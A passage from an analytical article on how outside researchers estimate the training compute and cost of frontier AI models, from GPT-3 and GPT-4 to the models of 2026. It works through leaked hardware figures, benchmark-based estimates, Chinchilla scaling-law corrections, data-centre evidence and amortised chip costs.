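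If Naver trained the 204-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, as it did its siblings, the compute was 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. At 150 billion tokens it was 1.8 × 10^23. The machine was fast enough for any of these. Naver put it into service in October 2020 and announced the model on 25 May 2021, more than 200 days later, and even the 560 billion tokens would have taken about 125. (The release credits the supercomputer with 700 petaFLOP/s, more than twice what 1,024 A100s can do at their dense peak, so it almost certainly quotes the sparse speed, and possibly a few more chips.)

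Cottier was therefore right to go below 6 × 10^23, but his stated reason does not support that choice. He said he rounded to the nearest half order of magnitude. The nearest such steps are 3.2 × 10^23 and 10^24, and on a logarithmic scale both 6 × 10^23 and 6.85 × 10^23 are closer to 10^24, so his rule would have raised the figure. Rounding down out of caution also makes the figure hard for later users to interpret, because what counts as cautious depends on the question. A low figure is cautious for judging whether the model passed the 10^23 threshold, but incautious for judging how far ahead OpenAI was.

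A better entry would have been about 3.5 × 10^23, the geometric mean of the results for 150 billion and 560 billion tokens. It would have given those two results as the range and noted that the length of the run was unknown. Cottier's 5 × 10^23 is within a factor of 1.5 of that estimate, and every value in the range meets his threshold, so the better entry would not change his decision to include the model.

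## How is compute estimated when the developer discloses almost nothing?

OpenAI published too little about GPT-4 for either of the standard calculations, and developers have disclosed as little about many of the leading models since then. Researchers instead estimate compute from leaked hardware figures, test scores, formulas that relate prediction error to compute, or evidence about the developer's chips and buildings. Each method replaces the missing figures with an assumption, which usually adds far more error than the arithmetic does.

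### GPT-4 from leaked figures

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* repeats the usual second-hand account of GPT-4, which comes from a leak published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to that account, OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, 95 days gives

25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

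Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 33%. Assuming 90 days of training at 30% utilisation gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and assuming 100 days at 50% gives 3.4 × 10^25, so the two results differ by less than a factor of 2.

Epoch AI uses the label "Speculative" for estimates that rest almost entirely on credible ranges for unreported quantities, and gives GPT-4 as its example. The label implies a much wider range, roughly 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The narrow range is valid only if the leak is accurate, and the calculation doesn't test that. A note from the bank JP Morgan also put the number of chips at 25,000, but it may have drawn on the same rumour. Even so, the label probably overstates the uncertainty. The lower end of its range is only about twice GPT-3's compute, which is hard to believe because GPT-4 is so much better.

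Published dates provide a partial check. OpenAI said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and had already trained GPT-3.5 on the same machine. It released GPT-3.5 in mid-March, so training GPT-4 took at most about five months. Even at 50% utilisation, 25,000 chips could have done only 5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. The dates rule out a much longer run, but they don't confirm the figure of 25,000 chips.

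Other entries depend on the GPT-4 figure. The startup Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI entered 10^25 instead, because Inflection had reported that much for its previous, weaker model. The correction was sensible, but it suggests that the GPT-4 estimate could be too low, because GPT-4 would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP if Inflection-2.5 took 10^25 and the 40% is accurate.

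Researchers can also estimate compute from what a developer says about cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. It lists 3.4 × 10^25, which is close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. The top of the range is about nine times the bottom, mostly because "a few" is vague. Anyone who later converts the compute back into dollars will get Anthropic's own figure and may mistake it for independent confirmation.

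### Reading compute off test scores

When there is no leak either, Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some language models from their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests such as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The estimates are possible because models trained with more compute tend to score higher.

Epoch AI collects benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits score against compute with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off near the maximum score. It uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question. It then takes the median of these estimates across all available benchmarks.

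The estimate depends heavily on which models are used for the fit, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

Suppose the curve for one benchmark passes through 50% at 10^24 FLOP, 73% at 10^25 and 88% at 10^26. A model that scores 80% would have used about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and one that scores 82% about 3.3 × 10^25. Near the top of the curve, the same two-point gap implies a much larger difference in compute. A score of 95% corresponds to 9 × 10^26 FLOP and 97% to 3 × 10^27. The method therefore needs benchmarks that the model is not close to mastering, and taking the median over many of them limits the error from any one.

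Epoch AI used cross-validation to test the accuracy of its estimates. It removed a model with known compute from the data, refitted the curves, and compared the resulting estimate with the true figure. It also ran the same test with the whole Llama 3 family removed at once.

| Removed from the fit | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
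| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

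The average error is a factor of 2.2, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. This is accurate enough to tell a model of 10^24 FLOP from one of 10^26, but not to decide whether a model is above a legal threshold. Five of the models in the table were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, but the method put two of them above it.

The test probably also overstates the method's accuracy. It can only use models whose compute is known, and those come mostly from developers who publish a lot. The models that need estimating come from companies with different methods, often better ones. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, which performed unusually well for its compute, is the worst in the table and is too high. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year to reach the same score, a curve fitted to 2024 models would overstate the compute of a 2026 model ninefold.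 Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because Google had released it later than the models in the fit.

Epoch AI also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Extra reinforcement learning and extra computation on each answer raise their scores, so estimates based on those scores would greatly overstate how much pretraining they had.

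Where possible, Epoch AI combines the benchmark estimate with what it knows about the developer's hardware, as it did in estimating 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI can only compare them roughly. Viewers preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI and Google both had more chips than Meta's training run required. Epoch AI concluded that Sora and Veo 2 probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but did not estimate a figure for either.

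### Why such figures spoil a study of performance

Anyone who studies how performance depends on compute has to leave out compute estimates derived from benchmark scores, because those estimates were made by assuming the relationship. If a researcher plots the scores of 20 models against their compute, and ten of the compute figures were read off a curve relating the two, those ten points will lie close to the curve however much compute the developers used. Compute will then seem to predict performance much better than it does.

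Benchmark-based estimates are a bigger problem in studies of efficiency. If a new model matches an older model's score with a tenth of the compute, its benchmark-based estimate will be roughly the older model's compute, and the researcher will miss the tenfold improvement in efficiency. Researchers can filter out these estimates using the database's methods column. Estimates that mix benchmarks with hardware evidence, like the one for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, are harder to classify, and it is safest to leave them out too.

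Epoch AI looked for large models by reviewing the big developers' releases and searching benchmark tables for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. This search would miss a small company's model that used 10^25 FLOP but performed poorly, and filtering by method does not correct for that. The resulting list had 33 models, plus 22 more that Epoch AI thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

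### Working back from prediction error

The scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model gives the prediction error, or loss, that a language model reaches with a given number of parameters and tokens. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. The formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

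Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the extra loss from the model being too small, and the last is the extra loss from too little training text.

Cottier used the formula to estimate the least compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-3. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the terms are 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251, and he gives the total loss as about 2.0025. The third term, the loss from limited text, is about four times the second, the loss from limited parameters, so OpenAI could have done better with a smaller model and more text.

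To find the cheapest such model, Cottier took compute as 6 × N × D and fixed a budget, so that choosing N also determined D. He then found the N with the lowest loss and reduced the budget until that lowest loss equalled GPT-3's. The result can also be worked out by hand. At the best split, a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss by exactly as much as the 1% cut in tokens that pays for it raises it. This happens when 0.34 times the parameter term equals 0.28 times the token term. The two terms have to add up to 2.0025 − 1.69 = 0.3125, so they must be 0.141 and 0.171. Solving each for its unknown gives 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens, and

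6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion = 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP,

a third of what GPT-3 took.

DeepMind's constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's 400-odd results from the position and colour of the dots on a chart in DeepMind's paper, then refitted the formula. They found that the published constants had been rounded, and changing the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the token term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. DeepMind's fitting software had also stopped before it reached the best fit, which members of the DeepMind team later confirmed. The early stop explains why DeepMind's reported margins of error were so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

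Repeating Cottier's calculation with the other two sets of constants gives the following.

| Constants | GPT-3's predicted loss | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Saving over GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, rounded (Cottier) | 2.0025 | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05 × 10^23 | 3.0 times |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 1.976 | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.009 | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.6 times |

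The correction hardly changes the predicted loss for GPT-3, but it nearly doubles the compute needed to match that loss and nearly triples the size of the model. The corrected answer has 19 tokens per parameter, while Cottier's has 78. DeepMind used 20 for Chinchilla, which is a good reason to trust the correction. The correction also agrees with DeepMind's two other ways of finding the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested DeepMind's method under various changes and confirmed its advice on this split.

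Cottier could not have known about the error in 2022, but it affects two of his conclusions. He thought that by December 2022 a group like EleutherAI could probably replicate GPT-3, partly because 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP was close to the 9.3 × 10^22 he attributed to GPT-NeoX-20B. Correcting the error doubles the first figure. But his practice of skipping models with fewer than 20 billion parameters looks safer than it did, because the corrected size of the cheapest GPT-3 equivalent is 41 billion.

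A scaling law can be used to calculate the least compute that could have reached a certain loss, which may differ from the compute a developer used. To estimate an undisclosed model's compute this way, a researcher would need to know the model's loss on the kind of text the law was fitted to, and would have to assume that the model's design and data were no better than DeepMind's in 2022.

Developers have recently begun to publish losses, but not in a form that helps estimate compute. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on the company's private code. Both are below the floor in DeepMind's formula, so no amount of compute would produce them under that formula. The floor depends on the data, and code is more predictable than general text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,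 responded with Anthropic's own curve, which puts the company's first Claude model, from 2023, at 0.313 and the recent Fable 5.2 at 0.237. The two companies measure on different data, so their figures can't be compared, and the first Claude model's loss of about a third of GPT-4's doesn't mean it predicted text three times as well.

### Chips, buildings and power

Large training runs need large buildings, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI compiles a database of AI data centres from satellite images and permits.

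The number of chips at a site can be estimated roughly from its power capacity. In its model database, Epoch AI estimates the power drawn by a training cluster by multiplying the rated power of the chips by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and, for 2025, by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one needs about 1,380 watts in all. By this formula, a site with 1.1 gigawatts could power about 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts a site of that capacity, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. This unit measures computing speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The two numbers differ partly because the site uses Amazon's own chips.

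Researchers can use a site's chip count to estimate the largest run it could do in a given time. At 40% utilisation, 700,000 H100-equivalents perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP a day, slightly more than GPT-4's entire training run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, made a similar comparison for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. It could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took to train. Seventy runs would total 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, about three times the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of.

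The gap shows how loose this upper bound is. A developer uses the same chips to run experiments, train several models at once and answer customers' questions. A satellite image doesn't show how the chips are divided among these uses, whether they have been installed, or which company rents them. A run can also exceed the bound if the developer spreads it over several sites. Evidence about a building is most useful when another source, such as a leak or a release date, establishes how long the run lasted.

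Chip sales give a second upper limit on a training run's compute. Epoch AI estimates sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates, because chipmakers often don't disclose exact numbers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the world total as of January 2026. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be around 2 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had used all of these for one 90-day run at 40% utilisation, it could have done about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, far more than any estimate of an actual run.

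Chip use is harder to estimate than chip ownership because developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, so Epoch AI keeps separate figures for each. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five developers, with 90% intervals, and counts research, training and customer use together.

Physical evidence can be collected without the developer's cooperation. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Cottier estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. But the estimate does not show which models Huawei trains there.

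### The undisclosed models of 2025 and 2026

The table gives estimates for some leading models of these years. The row for GPT-4.5's hardware uses Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and days, but we converted them to FLOP for this comparison.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Apparently benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 | Size of cluster and length of run |
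| GPT-5 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Reasoning about OpenAI's methods and deadlines |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware and company statements |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's largest known run as of September 2026 |
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Above 10^25, no figure | Performance and the developer's resources |
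| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26 | Statement by Anthropic |

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best case for comparing methods. For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on a third-party estimate and its own analysis of satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, 40,000 chips running for 90 days at 30% utilisation gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and 100,000 chips running for 165 days at 50% gives 7 × 10^26. These extremes are unlikely because all three inputs would have to fall at the same end of their ranges. The middle of the range is about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

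The benchmark figure is a quarter of that, below even the lowest hardware figure, and puts GPT-4.5 under California's threshold of 10^26 rather than over it. The hardware estimate is more credible, provided that OpenAI used most of the cluster for this run, because GPT-4.5's test scores were low for its size. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have released, reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores only 137 on a combined index of capabilities, where o3 scores 149. A benchmark curve would therefore have assigned o3 more compute than GPT-4.5, although o3's pretraining loss is almost the same as the older GPT-4o's.

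Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an argument rather than a number for GPT-5. It argues that new reinforcement learning techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. It also argues that scaling those techniques up on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken experiments, data and time that OpenAI lacked under pressure from competitors, so OpenAI applied them to a smaller model. This is plausible, but it's an inference from OpenAI's incentives, and Epoch AI admits that its tenfold figure rests on limited data. It adds that the whole GPT-5 project, including experiments, probably used more compute than the GPT-4.5 project.

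The article also predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's loss figures neither confirm this nor rule it out. They fall steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, without saying how much each contributed.

Reinforcement learning makes all of these estimates less certain. For OpenAI's reasoning models up to early 2025, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the model they started from. A thirtyfold range had little effect on the estimated total while the addition was small, but it would matter a great deal for a developer that uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

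Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, rests on a long chain of inference. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably taken 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4, being larger, had almost certainly taken more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4's compute might be comparable to that of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, whose figures are also estimates. The range for Opus 4 is centred on 10^26 on a logarithmic scale, but Epoch AI's entry for the model is 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the Californian threshold.

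On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less. This makes the estimate for Opus 4, a 2025 model, look high, though it doesn't contradict it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained that better algorithms had driven most of the recent progress, so total training compute had become a poor guide to capability. If so, estimates based on test scores are now likely to be much too high for the best developers.

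McCandlish's statement is meant to support Anthropic's argument, made since June 2026, that the threshold for regulating large developers should drop to 10^25. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, a flattering claim that outsiders cannot check. But the company has the real figures, and he made a specific claim about a specific threshold, so his statement is better evidence than any outside estimate of the same models.

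The statement is also hard to enter in a database. "Most" doesn't identify the models, and it is unclear whether the total includes the compute a larger model used to generate training text, which EU law counts. Even for a named model, "below 10^26" wouldn't fit a column that holds a single number.

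## How is training compute turned into a cost in dollars?

Researchers convert training compute into dollars by multiplying it by a price per operation. Even when they agree on the compute, their costs can differ tenfold, because some use the price of renting chips and others the cost of owning them, and some count only the final training run while others count the whole project. In 2022, for example, Cottier estimated the compute cost of the whole GPT-3 project at $49 million, while in 2024 he and his co-authors estimated GPT-3's hardware cost at $4 million.

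### Cottier's formula

In 2022 Cottier modelled the compute budget of a project as

cost = K × Q × D × C / U

- K is the experiment multiplier, which he set at 3 on the strength of one researcher's remark.
- Q is the training compute of the final run, in petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP).
- C is the cloud rental price per petaFLOP, for a chip running at its peak speed.
- D is the fraction of that price the developer really pays.
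- U is utilisation.

To get C, Cottier took Google Cloud's on-demand price for an A100, which is $2.934 an hour with no commitment to keep renting. At its peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, the chip can do about 1,120 petaFLOP in an hour, so C is $0.0026 per petaFLOP. The formula divides by U because a developer who gets half the peak speed has to rent for twice as long. A one-year commitment on Google Cloud cut the price by 37%, which makes D 0.63. For developers who own their chips, Cottier assumed that D is always 0.3.

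Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^8 petaFLOP, so Q × C is about $816,000. The other three terms adjust this figure to what a particular team would spend.

| Team | K | D | U | K × D / U | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab with its own chips | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | $1.0 million |
| Startup with experienced engineers | 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 3.5 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with little experience, renting | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | 10.5 | $8.6 million |

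All three teams train the same model on the same type of chip, but the last spends nearly nine times as much as the first. The multiplier accounts for a factor of 2.5, chip prices for 2.1 and utilisation for 1.7. Cottier published rounder estimates, concluding that a leading lab could replicate GPT-3 for about $2 million (90% interval $0.5 million to $5 million) and that four people with two years of experience between them would need about $10 million ($3 million to $30 million).

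The formula covers only compute, not salaries or the cost of the training text. Its utilisation figure must be an average over all the hours a team pays for. For EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, that average is about 29% instead of the reported 37.5%, which raises the estimated cost by 29%.

### GPT-3 and OPT-175B

Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that OPT-175B, which Meta trained about two years later, cost $1.7 million (90% interval $1.5 million to $2.3 million). He attributed most of the sevenfold fall to hardware. OpenAI had used V100 chips, while Meta used A100s, which by 2022 rented for about the same price. He estimated that an A100 could be up to six times as efficient because it is 2.5 times as fast and has 2.5 times the memory, so fewer chips can hold the model.

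Counting both advantages in full probably overstates the gain, because memory affects the cost only through the time chips spend waiting for one another, which is part of utilisation. The $12 million figure also implies that OpenAI achieved a utilisation of only 17%, since at $2.93 an hour it would buy 4.1 million V100-hours. At 30% utilisation the run would have cost about $7 million, near the bottom of Cottier's interval of $5 million to $33 million.

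He also estimated that an average developer would have paid $2.6 million ($1.4 million to $5.3 million) to replicate GPT-3 by May 2022. At the extremes, he estimated $0.5 million for a team with its own chips, 50% utilisation and one uninterrupted run, and $8.1 million for a team that paid the full rental price, had 20% utilisation and lost half its compute to restarts. Neither extreme includes the cost of experiments.

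The cheapest option was a smaller model trained on more text, following DeepMind's scaling law. Cottier estimated its cost at $0.29 million on owned chips and $0.96 million on rented ones. Besiroglu and colleagues' correction to the scaling law nearly doubles the compute, which raises these costs to about $0.5 million and $1.7 million.

### Why the total is $49 million

Multiplying GPT-3's $12 million by a K of 3 gives $36 million, but Rethink Priorities' published summary lists a total of $49 million. Cottier more likely reached the higher total by combining ranges than by using a K of 4 (roughly $49 million divided by $12 million), because the average of a product of lopsided ranges is higher than the product of their middle values.

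The range for the cost of the final run, $5 million to $33 million, has a midpoint of about $12.8 million on a logarithmic scale. The top of the range is $20 million above that midpoint and the bottom only $8 million below it, so the high values pull the average up. If the cost follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the mean is $15.2 million. K ranges from 2 to 5, with a midpoint of 3.2 on the same scale and a mean of 3.3. Multiplying the two means gives $50 million, almost exactly Cottier's total, while multiplying the midpoints gives $41 million.

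OPT-175B fits the same explanation. Its interval is narrow, so skew hardly matters, and the means multiply to $6.2 million against Cottier's $6 million.

The $12 million is therefore close to a median and the $49 million is a mean, although Cottier's table lists them one above the other. The median of $41 million is the better estimate of what the GPT-3 project probably cost, since the true figure is as likely to be above it as below. The mean is better for adding up the costs of many models.

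### Charging a run for the value its chips lose

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) replaced the rental price with an estimate of the value the hardware loses during the training run. They collected 142 prices for 24 kinds of chip and applied the method to 41 models that were each among the ten largest by training compute when released.

GPT-4 shows how it works. The inputs here are the leaked figures of 25,000 A100 chips and about 95 days.

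1. **Price the cluster.** An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66 and the network between servers by 1.23, which makes about $30,600 per chip and $770 million for the cluster. Cottier and colleagues give $800 million.
2. **Reduce the price for age.** Chips lose value as newer ones do more work per dollar, and the method assumes a fall of 28% a year. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so the run began around May, 1.7 years after buyers could get A100s. By then each was worth about $17,500.
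3. **Charge the run for its hours.** At the start of a run, value is falling at a rate of 32% a year (the 28% is lower because the fall slows as the value shrinks). That is about 64 cents an hour, and 57 million chip-hours cost $37 million.
4. **Add electricity.** With its share of the server, an A100 is rated at about 0.8 kilowatts. Servers draw around 75% of their rated power on average, cooling and other losses add 10%, and power costs about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That comes to 5 cents per chip-hour, or $3 million.

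The total is $40 million, which matches the published estimate. The Epoch database lists Llama 2-70B at $1.1 million for 1.72 million chip-hours, which is also 64 cents an hour.

Google's TPU chips are harder to price because Google doesn't sell them. For each generation, Cottier and colleagues estimated what a chip cost to make and what a comparable GPU would have sold for, then took the geometric mean of the two, which was always about $5,000 per chip. Their 90% interval is 0.2 to 5 times the estimate for costs based on TPUs and 0.3 to 4 times for costs based on GPUs.

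### Is owning really 70% cheaper than renting?

The amortised method provides a check on Cottier's assumption that an owned chip costs 30% of the on-demand price. A new A100 loses about $1.13 of its value in an hour of use, which is 38% of Google's hourly price of $2.93. The hourly loss falls to 82 cents after one year and 59 cents after two, or 28% and 20% if the rental price hasn't changed. Writing off the same $30,600 evenly over four years gives 87 cents an hour, or 30%. So 30% was a fair guess for A100s in 2021 and 2022, but the right value depends on the age of the chip.

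The amortised figure is also a low estimate of the cost of ownership, because it leaves out the building, the technicians and the interest on loans, and counts only the hours the run used. If a cluster is idle 30% of the time, spreading the cost of the idle hours over the busy ones raises the 28% figure to 40%.

Cottier and colleagues found that cloud prices gave costs about twice as high as the amortised method on average, which suggests a D of about 0.5. They normally used the cloud price for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they requested from cloud companies were well below the listed prices. The 0.5 is therefore a fraction of a different price from the 0.3.

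Renting a large cluster does not guarantee a large discount. Meta's engineers wrote in the OPT-175B logbook that their rented cluster cost $2,500 an hour. It had 992 chips, so each cost $2.52 an hour, or 86% of Google's on-demand price.

### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra under four definitions

Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index first published the cloud-price estimates in the table. Cottier and colleagues report the amortised costs of the final runs and the $90 million for GPT-4's development hardware. The remaining figures are calculated from the shares and multiplier in their paper.

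| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Final run at cloud prices | $78 million | $191 million |
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | $30 million |
| Compute for the whole development | About $90 million | About $65 million |
| Whole development, staff included | $140–190 million | About $130 million |

Training Gemini Ultra cost more than twice as much as training GPT-4 at cloud prices, but a quarter less in amortised cost. The difference comes from the TPUs, since Google's rental price includes a profit that the amortised cost leaves out. Given the uncertainty intervals, GPT-4's amortised cost could be from $12 million to $160 million and Gemini Ultra's from $6 million to $150 million, so the method can't be used to tell which run cost more.

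Cottier and colleagues replaced the K of 3, which rested on a single remark, with a range of 1.2 to 4 and a median of 2.2. K is the ratio of the compute used in a model's whole development to the compute used in its main training run. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 took 14% as much compute as the main run, so K was at least 1.14 for that model. Smaller models used 63% of the compute in the BLOOM project, which makes K about 2.7. Meta's estimate for OPT-175B was roughly 2, and a study of Meta's AI infrastructure found one unit of experimentation for every two of training.

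"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates staff costs from the lists of contributors: 25 people for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. For most models it assumes that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the project and earned $330,000 a year including shares. Both figures are guesses with wide ranges, and the number of names on a paper depends partly on how readily its authors give credit. For 428 of Gemini's contributors the paper assumes a median of only 1% of a full-time job, and it acknowledges that the total may still be too high.

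On these assumptions, staff made up 29–49% of the development cost of the four models studied, which also included GPT-3 and OPT-175B, while hardware made up 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Leaving out equity pay reduces the staff portion to between a fifth and a third. For the final training run alone, chips account for 44% of the cost on average, the rest of the server for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%.

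In 2022 Cottier had estimated a much smaller share for labour. In his rough model of an average GPT-3-like project, compute cost 16 times as much as staff, whom he put at $1.7 million, counting only salaries. He put the cost of GPT-3's unprocessed dataset at $0.66 million. Labour's share is higher in later estimates partly because they include equity and benefits, and partly because they value the same chips at much less.

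The lower chip value also explains most of the twelvefold gap between the $49 million and $4 million estimates for GPT-3. Dividing $4 million by the multiplier of 2.2 gives about $1.8 million for the final run, while the 2022 figure was $12 million, or 6.6 times as much. The smaller multiplier accounts for another factor of 1.4, and the switch from a mean to a median accounts for 1.4 more. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, so it probably paid an amount between the two estimates.

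### Checking the estimates against known bills

Very few developers have published both their chip-hours and what they paid. Cottier and colleagues found two.

Multiplying the $2,500 an hour in Meta's logbook by 793.5 hours gives a cost of $1.98 million for OPT-175B. The cloud estimate was $1.5 million and the amortised estimate was $0.7 million. The amortised estimate was bound to be too low because Meta was renting the hardware. Cottier's 2022 estimate of $1.7 million was closer to the logbook figure than either.

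But the $1.98 million is probably too low as well. It is based on 793.5 hours, or 33 days, but the run lasted 56 to 63 days. The 33 days are 52–59% of that period, which matches the job's recorded uptime, so the 793.5 hours must be the time when training was under way. A cloud company charges for a reserved cluster whether or not the job is running, so Meta's bill for the whole period would have been $3.4 million to $3.8 million, well outside Cottier's interval.

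BLOOM was trained on a French public supercomputer with a grant worth €3 million for the whole project. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, and the same share of the grant is about $1.2 million. The cloud estimate was $2.0 million, and the paper gives the amortised estimate as $0.8 million in one place and $0.9 million in another. The grant-based figure falls between the two estimates, as one would expect when a public body charges less than a cloud company.

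### How fast costs have grown

The amortised cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At cloud prices, the cost grew 2.5-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues regard the agreement as a sign that the trend is robust, but both methods multiply a price by the same chip-hours, so the agreement would not reveal an error in the chip-hours. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raises the rate to about 2.9-fold a year.

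"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" projected that a training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, that is about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost $700 million to rent at $2 an hour, or perhaps half that if the chips were bought and their price amortised. The projection therefore looks somewhat high for runs that outsiders know about, but it was within a factor of three of the amortised estimate, over a period in which costs were projected to grow 28-fold.

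### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

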